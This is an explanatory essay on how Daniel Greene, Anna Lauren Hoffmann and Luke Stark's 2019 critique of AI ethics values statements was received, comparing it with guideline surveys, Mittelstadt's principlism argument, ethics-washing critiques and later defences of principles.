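# The Reception of Daniel Greene's Critique of AI Ethics Principles

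## What the 2019 paper argued

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, by Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark, was published on 8 January 2019 in the proceedings of the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. The three authors examined values statements from seven organisations, which are public documents setting out principles for developing or using artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that the drafters assumed AI was inevitable, left its ethics to experts, and mostly excluded from debate how AI companies do business and whether some systems should exist at all.

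None of the three authors trained as a computer scientist. Greene, at the University of Maryland's College of Information Studies, is an interpretive social scientist with a doctorate in American Studies, according to the university's *Daniel Greene*. Hoffmann worked at the University of Washington's Information School, and her specialisms include critical data studies and discourse analysis. Stark, a media historian by training, held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research Montreal, in a group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Quartz's *Luke Stark*. The critique therefore came partly from inside the industry. Microsoft belonged to the Partnership on AI, one of the seven organisations, and the paper names Microsoft as a sponsor of another, OpenAI.

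The values statements came out of a debate that was already some years old. In reports issued between 2014 and 2016, the Obama White House backed "big data" but warned, in the terms of American civil rights law, that it could discriminate. According to Greene and colleagues, later academic work largely followed that programme. Computer scientists looked for technical remedies for bias, and companies and research communities began to draft principles. But people disagreed about what the principles meant. After researchers showed that face recognition software worked poorly on darker skin, Microsoft promoted its efforts to make its product work across all skin tones. The technologist Nabil Hassein asked whose interests machines would serve if they could reliably identify Black people, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson warned against confusing inclusion in surveillance with justice. Greene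 and his co-authors thought that values statements smoothed over disputes like this one.

### How the authors read the statements

Greene and his co-authors started from values in design, the study of how human values enter technology through design decisions. Stark wrote his doctorate under Helen Nissenbaum, according to IVADO's *Luke Stark*, and the paper credits Nissenbaum and Batya Friedman as pioneers of the field. Research on values in design can show that a system favours some people over others, but it explains less about why designers reason about right and wrong as they do. For that, the paper draws on the sociology of business ethics.

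Greene and colleagues took the idea of a "moral background" from the sociologist Gabriel Abend's 2014 book of that name. Abend separates particular moral claims from the assumptions beneath them about what ethics is and how it works. For example, it is a moral claim that a lending program should not disadvantage women. The background assumptions include the ideas that the wrong is a measurable property of the software, that a specialist should look for it, and that a better design will fix it. Two people can disagree about the claim while sharing all of these assumptions. Abend also described the history of business ethics as a repeating cycle in which scandal leads to outrage, and business ethicists then build institutions and preach that good morals are good business until the next scandal. Greene and colleagues saw the same cycle in Silicon Valley, and used Facebook's routine apologies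 as their example.

They studied this background using frame analysis, a method that examines what texts make prominent, what they leave out, and which problems and solutions they make seem obvious. The lead author annotated the statements and developed categories while reading rather than starting from a fixed list, an approach called inductive coding. For instance, the code "expertise" was applied to a passage that highlighted academic credentials, then grew to cover any decision requiring expert knowledge, and later split into sub-codes such as "technical" and "legal". The other two authors collated and reviewed the themes and noted where the statements diverged, and some of these differences led the team to recode. They report no measure of agreement among the three of them, which is common in interpretive work, but it means readers have to judge each theme by the quotations.

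The seven organisations were a mixed group:

- the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brought together Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, with universities and civil rights groups as second-tier partners
- the Montreal Declaration, the work of academics and industry practitioners in that city
- the Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now drafted
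- OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company
- the Center for Humane Technology, which former technology company insiders set up to oppose addictive design
- FATML (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning), a research gathering that became an annual conference
- the AI ethics board of Axon, the police equipment company formerly called Taser

The authors chose these seven texts as "high-profile" statements from independent institutions, which excludes governments, and give no other selection criteria. Seven hand-picked texts can show that a way of thinking exists and how its ideas fit together, but not how common it is. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* is also an awkward fit, since it describes the center's early work as focused on social media, with AI coming later.

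The paper dates the statements it studies from December 2015 to May 2018, with OpenAI's the oldest. But the OpenAI text it quotes is the company's Charter, which was new when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it in April 2018. The Montreal text was a draft with seven values. The organisers took it to more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders before settling on ten principles, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. The final version came out five weeks before the paper, on 4 December 2018, the date of Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It is bolder than the draft. Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* calls for democratic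 control of AI, warns of monopolies, and lists purposes for which AI must not be developed. The paper's remarks about Montreal don't apply to that version.

Finally, the authors used only texts as evidence. They did not study what the organisations did afterwards, or whether anyone inside them consulted the principles when making a decision.

### The seven themes

All seven organisations accepted that human values shape technology. Greene and his co-authors call this "no small concession", given how often Silicon Valley companies describe their products as neutral tools. They also found seven other themes that the organisations' statements shared.

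Greene and his coauthors use the phrase "universal concerns, objectively measured" for the belief that AI affects everyone, that people everywhere can discuss it in one moral language, and that measurement can deal with the harms. The FATML principles, set out by Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, are a good example of the belief in measurement. Their accuracy principle calls for developers to identify and log sources of error throughout a system and its data.

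The theme of "expert oversight" is that few people act on the concern, even though it may be universal. In the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, members promise to "educate and listen to the public". Greene and colleagues read the Partnership's material as dividing people into experts, who make AI happen, and everyone else, to whom it happens. The theme fits the Partnership better than it fits the human rights groups. *The Toronto Declaration* goes beyond consultation by suggesting that affected groups have "decision-making power" over design, testing and review when states use machine learning (software that learns patterns from data).

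"Values-driven determinism" combines two ideas that are in tension. One is technological determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive and change society whatever people choose. The other is that people put values into AI and are responsible for the results. In its Charter, OpenAI anticipates "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promises to make them safe and beneficial. The authors argue that the drafters of AI ethics principles left room for human choice but gave most of it to the experts who design the systems. A clause in the Charter that the paper does not discuss supports this reading. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing and start assisting the rival, which assumes that someone will build the system.

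Greene and his co-authors argue that the ethics statements treat the technology as inevitable and so leave only its design open to moral judgement. They call this "design as locus of ethical scrutiny" and observe that no statement scrutinises business decisions in the same way. The Montreal drafters did raise the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle that followed was about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination, and it left the companies out. Greene and his co-authors also suggest that this outlook kept critical researchers off the bodies that wrote the statements. They present this as speculation, since they had no access to how the organisations chose their members.

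"Better building" is the theme that later debates about refusing to build AI systems bear on most directly, and the main example is Axon. The company announced its ethics board in April 2018 "to ensure any AI technology in public safety is developed responsibly", in the words of its chief executive, Rick Smith, which Axon (2018) published. Smith also thought it would be "naive and counterproductive" to deny the police such technology, as Engadget's *Axon opens ethics board to guide its use of AI* (2018) reported, and the board had no veto. (Its members later resigned over a plan for drones armed with Tasers, the subject of The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).)

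From this and the other statements, Greene and colleagues conclude that no organisation offered not building as an alternative. The closest they found was a line in the Toronto text saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system where risks are too high. Their claim that there were no other red lines for states or companies is too strong. Their own paper mentions the Partnership's pledge to oppose AI that would violate human rights. The version of *The Toronto Declaration* they quote also says that states "must refrain" from using discriminatory tools and should keep unaccountable systems out of high-risk settings. (The current text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, strengthens the line about companies to "should not deploy".) A narrower claim is probably correct, that the drafters banned bad outcomes in general terms but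 did not name particular products that nobody should build.

Naming specific products was possible in 2018. On the day of Axon's announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and 41 other organisations, by EFF's count, wrote to the new board. They argued that some products, chiefly real-time face recognition on police body cameras, were "categorically unethical to deploy" (EFF 2018). Google's AI principles, published too late for the paper's sample, also ruled out some applications, including weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces AI principles that prohibit its use in weapons*.

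Axon also illustrates "stakeholder-driven legitimacy", the idea that a decision becomes ethical if enough people review it. The eight board members included computer scientists, privacy specialists, a police chief and a sheriff. They would meet twice a year, and Axon would publish one or two reports annually to show its commitment to transparency. Greene and his co-authors point out that none of this commits the company to any particular decision. The civil rights groups objected for a different reason, writing in their letter that the process would have no legitimacy, however many experts took part, unless the voices of people in heavily policed neighbourhoods were at its centre.

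The last theme, "machine translation", refers to the demand that AI systems explain themselves, so that the machine in effect becomes a party to the discussion. Under the FATML principles, developers should make sure they can explain an algorithm's decisions to the people affected "in non-technical terms".

### Heard but transformed

Greene and colleagues conclude that the statements leave the ethics of AI to technical and design experts, with lawyers in second place, and shield it from democratic intervention. This approach rests on the idea that poor ethics lead to bad designs and bad designs lead to harm. Greene and colleagues think other explanations are equally plausible. Harm might come from new tools interacting unpredictably once they are in use, or from large corporations that dominate politics and answer to nobody, and better design principles would do little about either.

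The authors also conclude that the statements look a lot like work in their own field, values in design. The drafters talk about context, consult stakeholders, and insist that people are responsible for what algorithms do. But the statements often leave out the purpose that critical scholars had attached to those methods, which was social justice or "equitable human flourishing". The authors place the moral background of the statements closer to conventional business ethics than to movements such as prison abolition or workplace democracy.

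Greene and his co-authors call this co-option, which means taking over critics' language while dropping the aims it served. It differs from ethics washing, the use of ethics talk to look responsible or avoid regulation, because co-option can be sincere. The paper's clearest example is from outside AI. The Center for Humane Technology attacked the business of capturing people's attention but proposed mostly design changes. The industry adopted many of them word for word, and Facebook took a new interest in "time well spent".

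The charge that ideas were taken from researchers is harder to sustain for FATML, because its principles were researchers' own attempt to put their field's ideas into a form that product managers could use. Eleven of the 13 people who signed them worked at universities, including Maryland and Washington, where Greene and Hoffmann taught, and a twelfth was at Microsoft Research, as Stark was. One could still say that the ideas lost their politics in the process.

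The paper closes with a warning to other critics. Scholars in this area were used to companies ignoring them, but the authors ask what happens if their critiques are instead "heard but transformed into something we might not recognize". Repeating the criticism more loudly wouldn't help then, because the companies would already claim to agree with it.

Greene and his co-authors name two movements that start from different assumptions. #TechWontBuildIt was a campaign for workplace democracy, aimed at companies that made software for war or immigrant detention. The Movement for Black Lives sought to correct the harms of police surveillance and to return the money spent on it to the communities affected. In both, people outside management claim a say in whether a system should exist, the question they found missing from the statements. But the paper mentions the movements in only one sentence,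 as subjects for future comparison, and does not work out what AI governance on either model would look like. Greene and Hoffmann co-wrote, with others, a 2020 book chapter on ways of governing AI, which the University of Washington lists as *Critical perspectives on governance mechanisms for AI/ML systems*.

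## The view that principles are a start and need enforcement

Three widely cited works from 2019 refer to *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*. Two are surveys of AI ethics guidelines, and the third compares AI ethics with medical ethics. All three broadly agree that principles are a reasonable start but too vague, and that someone has to turn them into practice and enforce them. Greene and colleagues objected instead to what the drafters took for granted, which can shape a precise, enforceable rule as easily as a vague one.

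### Two surveys of guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88% of which came out after 2016. Companies and government agencies wrote the most. The collection includes five of the seven statements that Greene and colleagues read, but not those of the Center for Humane Technology and Axon's board.

The researchers tagged relevant passages, then sorted the ethics-related tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The five most common were transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (avoiding harm, 60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The least common were dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

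Drafters agree less than these numbers suggest. Under justice and fairness, Jobin and colleagues grouped everything from removing bias to sharing the benefits of AI, so a company that promises cleaner training data and a union that wants redistribution each add one to the total. They point out this problem and describe four kinds of divergence: how drafters interpret a principle, why they think it matters, what issues or people they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. Drafters differ in all four ways on transparency. Some want developers to disclose source code, while others want them to disclose a system's limitations. Their reasons for valuing openness include reducing harm and building trust, and some apply it to the use of data while others apply it to automated decisions. Data protection offices and nonprofits mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical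 solutions.

In their introduction, Jobin and colleagues take from Greene and colleagues the points that organisations issuing guidelines have an interest in shaping AI ethics to suit their own priorities, and that companies might use principles to "render a social problem technical". Alongside the second point, they cite Ben Wagner on using ethics to escape regulation. That point is narrower than the original, since Greene and colleagues found technical and legal experts in charge across all seven statements, including those that no company wrote. The survey's finding about audits gives the narrower version some independent support. The survey omits Greene and colleagues' arguments about inevitability, business decisions and the option of not building.

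The smaller survey, Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), compared 21 prominent guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in 17 of them each. He noticed that the most common principles were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes. Several technology companies already offered software for detecting or reducing bias, for example. Only one guideline covered the hidden labour and resources that AI requires, such as data labelling and energy. Hagendorff concluded that AI ethics treats systems as isolated objects that experts can optimise.

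That is very close to what Greene and colleagues argued, but Hagendorff mentions their paper only in a list of earlier studies. His conclusion is therefore a parallel to theirs, and it is better evidence for their argument because he reached it separately, by counting. He explains the pattern differently. Greene and his co-authors trace it to conventional business ethics. Hagendorff draws on the psychologist Carol Gilligan's contrast between a calculating ethics of justice and an ethics of care, and he connects the first to the shortage of women among the guidelines' authors (women were 37.1% of those named).

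A count of principles can't show which way the causation runs in Hagendorff's finding. Drafters may have favoured fairness because engineers could offer a fix, or engineers may have worked on fairness because the public was already worried about it.

### The OpenAI Charter, counted and read

Both surveys and the paper include the OpenAI Charter, so their methods can be compared on the same text. Jobin and colleagues code it mainly under beneficence, or doing good. They record OpenAI's aim of making AI benefit humanity, by means that include limiting the concentration of power and minimising conflicts of interest. Greene and colleagues read the Charter as evidence of determinism because OpenAI takes the arrival of highly capable systems for granted.

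Both readings are accurate. A sentence can promise to make AI beneficial while assuming that AI will be built, but only the promise is a principle. The table of eleven principles therefore doesn't show how many of the 84 groups of drafters thought AI was inevitable.

A count of ethical points also depends on the categories used. Hagendorff counts only four in the Charter, the fewest of any guideline in his survey. His table has rows for cybersecurity and whistleblower protection, but none for AI that exceeds human ability, the Charter's main subject.

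Seven hand-picked texts could not have shown that solidarity is rare, or that companies and regulators favour different remedies. Researchers who count principles also have to deal with passages that don't fit their argument. OpenAI's Charter makes commitments about the concentration of power and conflicts of interest, which are partly matters of how a company does business. Greene and colleagues mention neither commitment, though they claim that business decisions never receive the same scrutiny as design in any of the statements. They could reply, probably rightly, that OpenAI was only promising to police itself, which is far from outside scrutiny, but their paper doesn't make this argument.

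The methods can be combined. Someone could record whether each of the 84 documents offers the option of not building, but they would first need a reading like the paper's to know that the question was worth asking.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Of the three works, Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) makes the most use of the paper. Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, began by noting that AI guidelines were converging on something like the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Reasoning about cases from a few general principles like these is called principlism. Mittelstadt asked what had made principlism work in medicine, as far as it had, and found four things that AI development lacked.

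The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and the law reinforces this with fiduciary duties, which are duties to put another person's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe such duties to their shareholders, whose interests may be quite different from those of the people a system affects.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic and dealt only with professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers have no comparable history, and they come from many disciplines with different norms.

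Third, hospitals have ways of turning principles into practice, such as review committees, precedents and institutional policies. Doctors rarely reason from the four principles directly. AI developers have no proven equivalent, and Mittelstadt argues that words like "fairness" hide real disagreements that surface only when somebody tries to apply those words.

For example, suppose a lending program assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will default. In both groups the program flags 80% of the future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags do default, so it is fair by those two measures. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. As long as the groups default at different rates and the program flags some people wrongly, it cannot equalise all three figures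 across the groups. A bank that has promised to be "fair" still has to decide which measure matters.

The last difference is accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas the main professional bodies in computing can only expel a member, who can then carry on working. Mittelstadt's best evidence here is a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño of research on unethical decisions at work. He reports that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on behaviour, and that codes made a difference only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. The research covered workplace codes in general, so it is indirect evidence about AI, but it supports both parts of the view that principles are a start and need enforcement.

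The strongest argument for that view is the history of medical ethics. Someone judging medical ethics by the code of 1847 would rightly have seen a profession writing its own paternalistic rules. It took more than a century of scandals, laws and committees to produce something better. Most AI guidelines were less than three years old in 2019, so it was early to dismiss them. Jobin and colleagues likewise say that "translation into practice must be the next step".

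Enforcement would hold companies to the commitments they have made, which answers people who think principles are empty. It doesn't answer Greene and colleagues, whose paper is about the commitments that nobody proposed. If a regulator made every promise in the OpenAI Charter legally binding, OpenAI would have to limit conflicts of interest and help a safety-conscious rival that was about to succeed, but it would still be building the systems.

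Mittelstadt partly makes this point. Two of his five closing recommendations draw directly on the paper. One is to shift from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations. Here he cites Greene and colleagues' observation that guidelines leave largely unquestioned the legitimacy of particular applications and the business interests behind them. The other is to treat ethics as a process instead of looking for technological solutions. Here he repeats their point that drafters blame harm on bad design, and uses their phrase "fundamentally technical, shielded from democratic intervention".

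Mittelstadt leaves out the critique's argument about inevitability, and therefore the option of not building an application. Questioning whether an application is legitimate could mean deciding against it, but he does not say so. For him, the work ahead is to "translate and implement our lofty principles".

### Licensing developers

Mittelstadt also recommends licensing the developers of high-risk AI, as governments license doctors. This proposal fits badly with the sociology that Greene and colleagues rely on. They cite work by Alan Gewirth and Mark Frankel for the view that professional codes "designate and defend social status and expertise" more than they enforce virtue. Mittelstadt cites the same article by Frankel, but for the idea that a profession is a self-governing community with shared aims.

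If the sociologists are right, a licence would give insiders control over who enters the field and who judges misconduct. The expert oversight that the paper found in the seven statements would then have the force of law. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of systems such as face recognition for the police first. But the civil rights groups that wrote to Axon's board in 2018 wanted real-time face recognition kept off body cameras entirely, and a licence would only certify the people who put it there. Mittelstadt also advises looking at organisations, but a licence applies to an individual.

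The sociology doesn't settle the matter, though, because a code can both protect a profession's status and restrain its members. A licence might even help people who want to refuse. Mittelstadt notes that employees who put the public's interests before the company's often suffer serious personal consequences. Engineers who could lose their licences for building a certain product could give their managers that reason for refusing. For that to work, the code would have to name products that no licensed engineer may build, so its effect would depend heavily on who writes it.

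Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, has since developed the idea in more detail, proposing a Hippocratic oath for AI engineers. Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI* reports that a witness brought up the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, making AI engineering a profession would involve accredited degrees, mandatory licences, independent bodies to write the codes, and penalties that include losing the licence.

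Sharma considers the worry about status and devotes a section to countering professional protectionism. Her focus on engineers rather than companies is harder to reconcile with the paper. She calls engineers the "people with the actual power to shape AI", while Greene and colleagues say that business practices tend to overpower the ethical concerns of individuals. In a later chapter, *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems* (2020), Stark, Greene and Hoffmann reviewed proposed mechanisms by asking how far each could lead to just and equitable outcomes for society. A licensing scheme would have to do more than raise professional standards to meet that test.

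### Are principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, gives the harshest verdict on principles, calling them meaningless, isolated and toothless. The charge of meaninglessness builds on Mittelstadt's point about vagueness. By "isolated" Munn means that the technology industry and computing courses largely ignore ethics, so a code has little to build on. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics was important but nobody said that their development practices took it into account. He also cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. By "toothless" he means that breaking a principle has no consequences.

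Munn rejects the view that principles are a start. He thinks they divert money and attention from better work, which includes both broad questions about oppression and narrow ones about accuracy and auditing. He is sometimes unfair to his allies. He criticizes Hagendorff for dismissing fairness and privacy as solved problems, when Hagendorff was complaining about technical solutions to technical problems.

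Greene and colleagues have a basic disagreement with Munn about whether values statements are useless, though Munn may sound like a blunter version of them. Greene and colleagues call the statements "powerful instruments for constructing and imposing a shared ethical frame". If so, the statements are far from useless to the organisations that issue them, even if no engineer ever consults one, because they influence what others think the ethical questions are.

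Elizabeth Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, similarly grants that principles are of limited use as a starting point for detailed rules, because they are so hard to translate into rules. But Seger argues that they also shape a profession's culture by influencing which problems its members notice and which solutions they consider. In medicine, for example, doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for autonomy helped to change that. A doctor who has absorbed the principle makes sure that patients understand their options, while one who hasn't will do the minimum that the consent rules require. Seger wants both principles and regulation, because people follow rules more willingly when they believe in them.

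This is a good answer to Mittelstadt, whom Seger names, and a partial answer to Munn. It doesn't answer Greene and colleagues, who agree with Seger that principles influence how professionals think but see that influence as a danger rather than a benefit. The principles that Seger hopes will change Silicon Valley include fairness, explainability and transparency, which are mostly qualities of a system that somebody has already decided to build.

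The medical example challenges the paper more than the AI ones do. Respect for autonomy took authority away from experts and gave patients the right to say no. Jobin and colleagues found a similar principle, freedom and autonomy, in 34 of the 84 AI guidelines they reviewed. The guidelines usually treated it as a matter of individual choice, though a few mentioned freedom from surveillance or from technological experimentation. One person's right to withhold consent still differs from a neighbourhood's right to keep a system out.

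A more recent defence, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), is aimed chiefly at Munn. Ratti distinguishes three kinds of work called AI ethics: judging the outputs and goals of systems against society's values, building values into the systems, and studying how systems and the practices around them change each other. He places most principlism in the first kind and argues that critics like Munn fault it for failing at the second. On this account, people weigh principles against one another, much as they do the provisions of a constitution, rather than follow them as rules, and they leave particular communities to work out detailed standards. Ratti therefore considers it unfair to call principles useless because engineers can't follow them like instructions.

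Ratti accepts Mittelstadt's point that AI development is not much like medicine, but replies that principlism does not need the comparison because its principles belong to a common morality that applies to all human conduct. The article does not cite Greene and colleagues. This reply would not satisfy them, because they question the assumption that everyone accepts a shared moral language.

One part of Ratti's argument does bear on the paper. If principlists judge the goals of systems, they can judge some goals unacceptable, and Ratti's example is the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain systems outright. Principles as such did not prevent the drafters of the seven statements from doing the same. Greene and colleagues never said they did, because their argument was about particular texts and the people who wrote them. But Ratti's defence also depends on a community that will do the hard work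 of turning principles into standards. For AI, much of that work happens inside companies, and Ratti acknowledges that ethicists there have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that may reduce profits.

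## Ethics washing, and the defence of moral reasoning

Some critics doubt that companies publish principles in order to follow them. They call the practice ethics washing, and Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, made an early and much-cited version of the charge. Wagner argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, so that "ethics" had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". (He credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.)

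One of Wagner's examples was a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. When asked why 1.6 million people's health data had been shared without a legal basis, she in effect blamed the British government. His other example was the European Commission, which planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply call for companies to respect those rights. Nobody can claim rights in court once they become voluntary guidelines. The Commission had threatened stricter rules but had not said what would trigger them, so companies would probably have to violate the rights often and publicly before anyone enforced them.

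Wagner didn't want to give up on ethics, and he proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously, including independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. He also thought that law and ethics "can and should meet" in the design of technology. Greene and colleagues found that the seven statements confined moral scrutiny to design. A company could meet all six of Wagner's conditions without asking whether a product should exist.

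### Two insiders

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, later supported the charge of ethics washing with his account of the European guidelines. He sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote them. Ben Green (2021), a different scholar from Daniel Greene, writes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that only four members were ethicists. Metzinger's task was to develop "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, but industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" removed them. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) wrote that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines and that industry strongly dominated them.

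This account has some support in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), the journal special issue that Green's article introduces. In it, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti cites research by Taylor and Dencik, who report that corporate members of the group insisted that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document".

Metzinger described ethics washing to Times Higher Education as cultivating ethical debate to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. Yet in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject". The EU later passed an AI Act that prohibits some systems, so the guidelines can at most have postponed regulation there.

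Green's other insider is Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, who had worked in the Media Lab's AI ethics group and with the Partnership on AI. In December 2019 Ochigame wrote that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions on controversial technologies. In Ochigame's account, the Partnership turned political questions about criminal justice into technical ones, and its recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda". Technology companies also funded researchers and conferences strategically.

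Some readers replied that Ochigame had overlooked the many scholars and activists who used AI ethics to expose harm. Green reports that others, including the scholar Safiya Noble, agreed with Ochigame, and that some of the industry's best-known critics did not see their work as AI ethics. The dispute was therefore partly about whom the label covered. Greene and colleagues had used it broadly, and their subtitle refers to a "movement for ethical artificial intelligence".

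### Why the remedies differ

Ethics washing is a gap between an organisation's words and its conduct. Greene and colleagues focused on what ethics statements leave out, and their argument would hold even if every signatory were sincere and kept every promise.

According to Green, Microsoft promised not to deploy face recognition "in scenarios that we believe will put democratic freedoms at risk", and also invested in AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company that supports military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. The words "we believe" make Microsoft the sole judge of which uses threaten freedom. Someone who sees ethics washing here would want an auditor or a court to hold Microsoft to its pledge. But an auditor could find that Microsoft had weighed every deal carefully and kept its word, and the people under surveillance would still have no say. Fixing that would require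 changing who decides, which auditing can't do.

The two complaints do overlap in Metzinger's story. Greene and colleagues read only published texts, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had proposed a ban and lost the argument, as somebody had in Brussels. Lobbying can therefore keep bans out of a text, just as a shared assumption that AI is inevitable can. Lobbying is a less plausible explanation for their absence from the Toronto Declaration or the FATML principles, neither of which was a company document.

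### The people who own ethics

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examined the employees who handle ethics inside companies, rather than public statements. The researchers interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics as part of their jobs or had made it a personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or sizeable offices in California. Most had strong technical backgrounds, and all but two were team leaders or principals. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, which included meetings of these "ethics owners".

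They found that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley shaped the work. The first was meritocracy, here the belief that talented insiders are the right people to judge ethical questions. Engineers, for example, sometimes decided whether a possible harm was technically realistic, and could dismiss it if they thought it wasn't. The second was that technology can solve social problems. A management consultant said that a company would have no issue with its AI "if your data is all good" and it had checked for fairness and bias. The third was faith in markets. Ethics owners felt pressure to avoid anything that hurt profits, and one said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

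The first two beliefs closely resemble the expert oversight and the focus on design that Greene and colleagues found in the seven statements. The interviews add most on business, which the drafters had hardly scrutinised but ethics owners discussed at length, talking about revenue, investors and competitors. At these companies, at least, public silence about business doesn't mean that people inside have overlooked the problem.

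Metcalf and colleagues also saw two dangers in how companies were setting up ethics work. One was that managing ethics as a form of risk would teach companies to tolerate small failures, as engineers and managers at NASA did before the Challenger shuttle disaster. The other was that companies would copy one another's responses to public scandals and so share blind spots, partly because they "rarely speak of products they chose not to launch".

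That last remark qualifies the 2019 paper. Companies do sometimes decide against a product, and one ethics owner had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening out problematic customers. Refusal can happen inside a company even when its published principles don't mention it. But when a company refuses in private, outsiders can't take part in the decision or use it as a precedent.

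Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the researchers thought it too early to know whether ethics owners would make their companies more ethical. (In a follow-up report, Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, traced many of the difficulties to a mismatch between an industry that is good at scalable solutions and harms that depend on specific contexts.)

*Owning Ethics* refers to the 2019 paper three times, most substantially in its conclusion, where Metcalf and colleagues quote the warning about critiques being "heard but transformed". They apply it to their own field, where critical researchers had at last gained a foothold in the industry and now had to ask whether they were "climbing the right hill". They respond by looking for a better way of doing ethics inside companies, and they acknowledge that ethics owners do not aim to stop the technology industry.

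### Who defines ethics

Green's article reviews the debate and contains no new interviews or coding. He sorts the criticisms of technology ethics into four groups: its principles are vague and toothless, it focuses on individual engineers and their designs, companies absorb it into their business strategies, and the result is ethics washing.

He makes fuller use of Greene and colleagues than Mittelstadt or Jobin and colleagues did. He takes up their argument that treating AI as inevitable leaves building it better as the only ethical option. He also links their point about co-option to research on how companies adopt diluted versions of social movements' demands.

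Green adds a precedent from science. In the 1970s, biologists alarmed by calls for public participation in genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants redefined what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. Green compares this restricted agenda to the removal of the red lines in Brussels. The comparison is useful because it shows experts narrowing a debate to protect their own autonomy when no technology company was involved.

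Green mainly concludes that people are fighting over what "ethics" means and who gets to define it, and that few of them doubt ethics is desirable. But he goes further than Greene and colleagues in suggesting that the narrowness of technology ethics may serve a purpose, because it diverts attention from companies' power and profits. That is a claim about motives, or at least about function, and it needs evidence from outside the texts. Besides the two insiders, Green cites Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, after it objected to a paper they had co-written on the harms of large language models. This is reasonable evidence about particular companies, but weak evidence about the human rights groups and academics in the 2019 sample, who had no such profits to protect.

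### Bietti's objection

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies misuse ethics but argues that some critics wrongly dismiss moral philosophy along with the corporate version, a mistake she calls "ethics bashing". Her examples in the 2021 version of the article include Paul Nemitz, who distinguished the problems of AI that could safely be left to ethics from those that needed law, and Philip Alston, who joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

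She mainly argues that these critics are already doing moral philosophy. Calling an ethics board a sham is a moral judgement, and so is saying that a law should replace it. Legislators have to decide what to forbid and why, and judges rely on moral and political commitments when they interpret the laws. Critics who set law or justice above ethics therefore give up the reasoning they need to show that one law is better than another, or that an arrangement is unjust.

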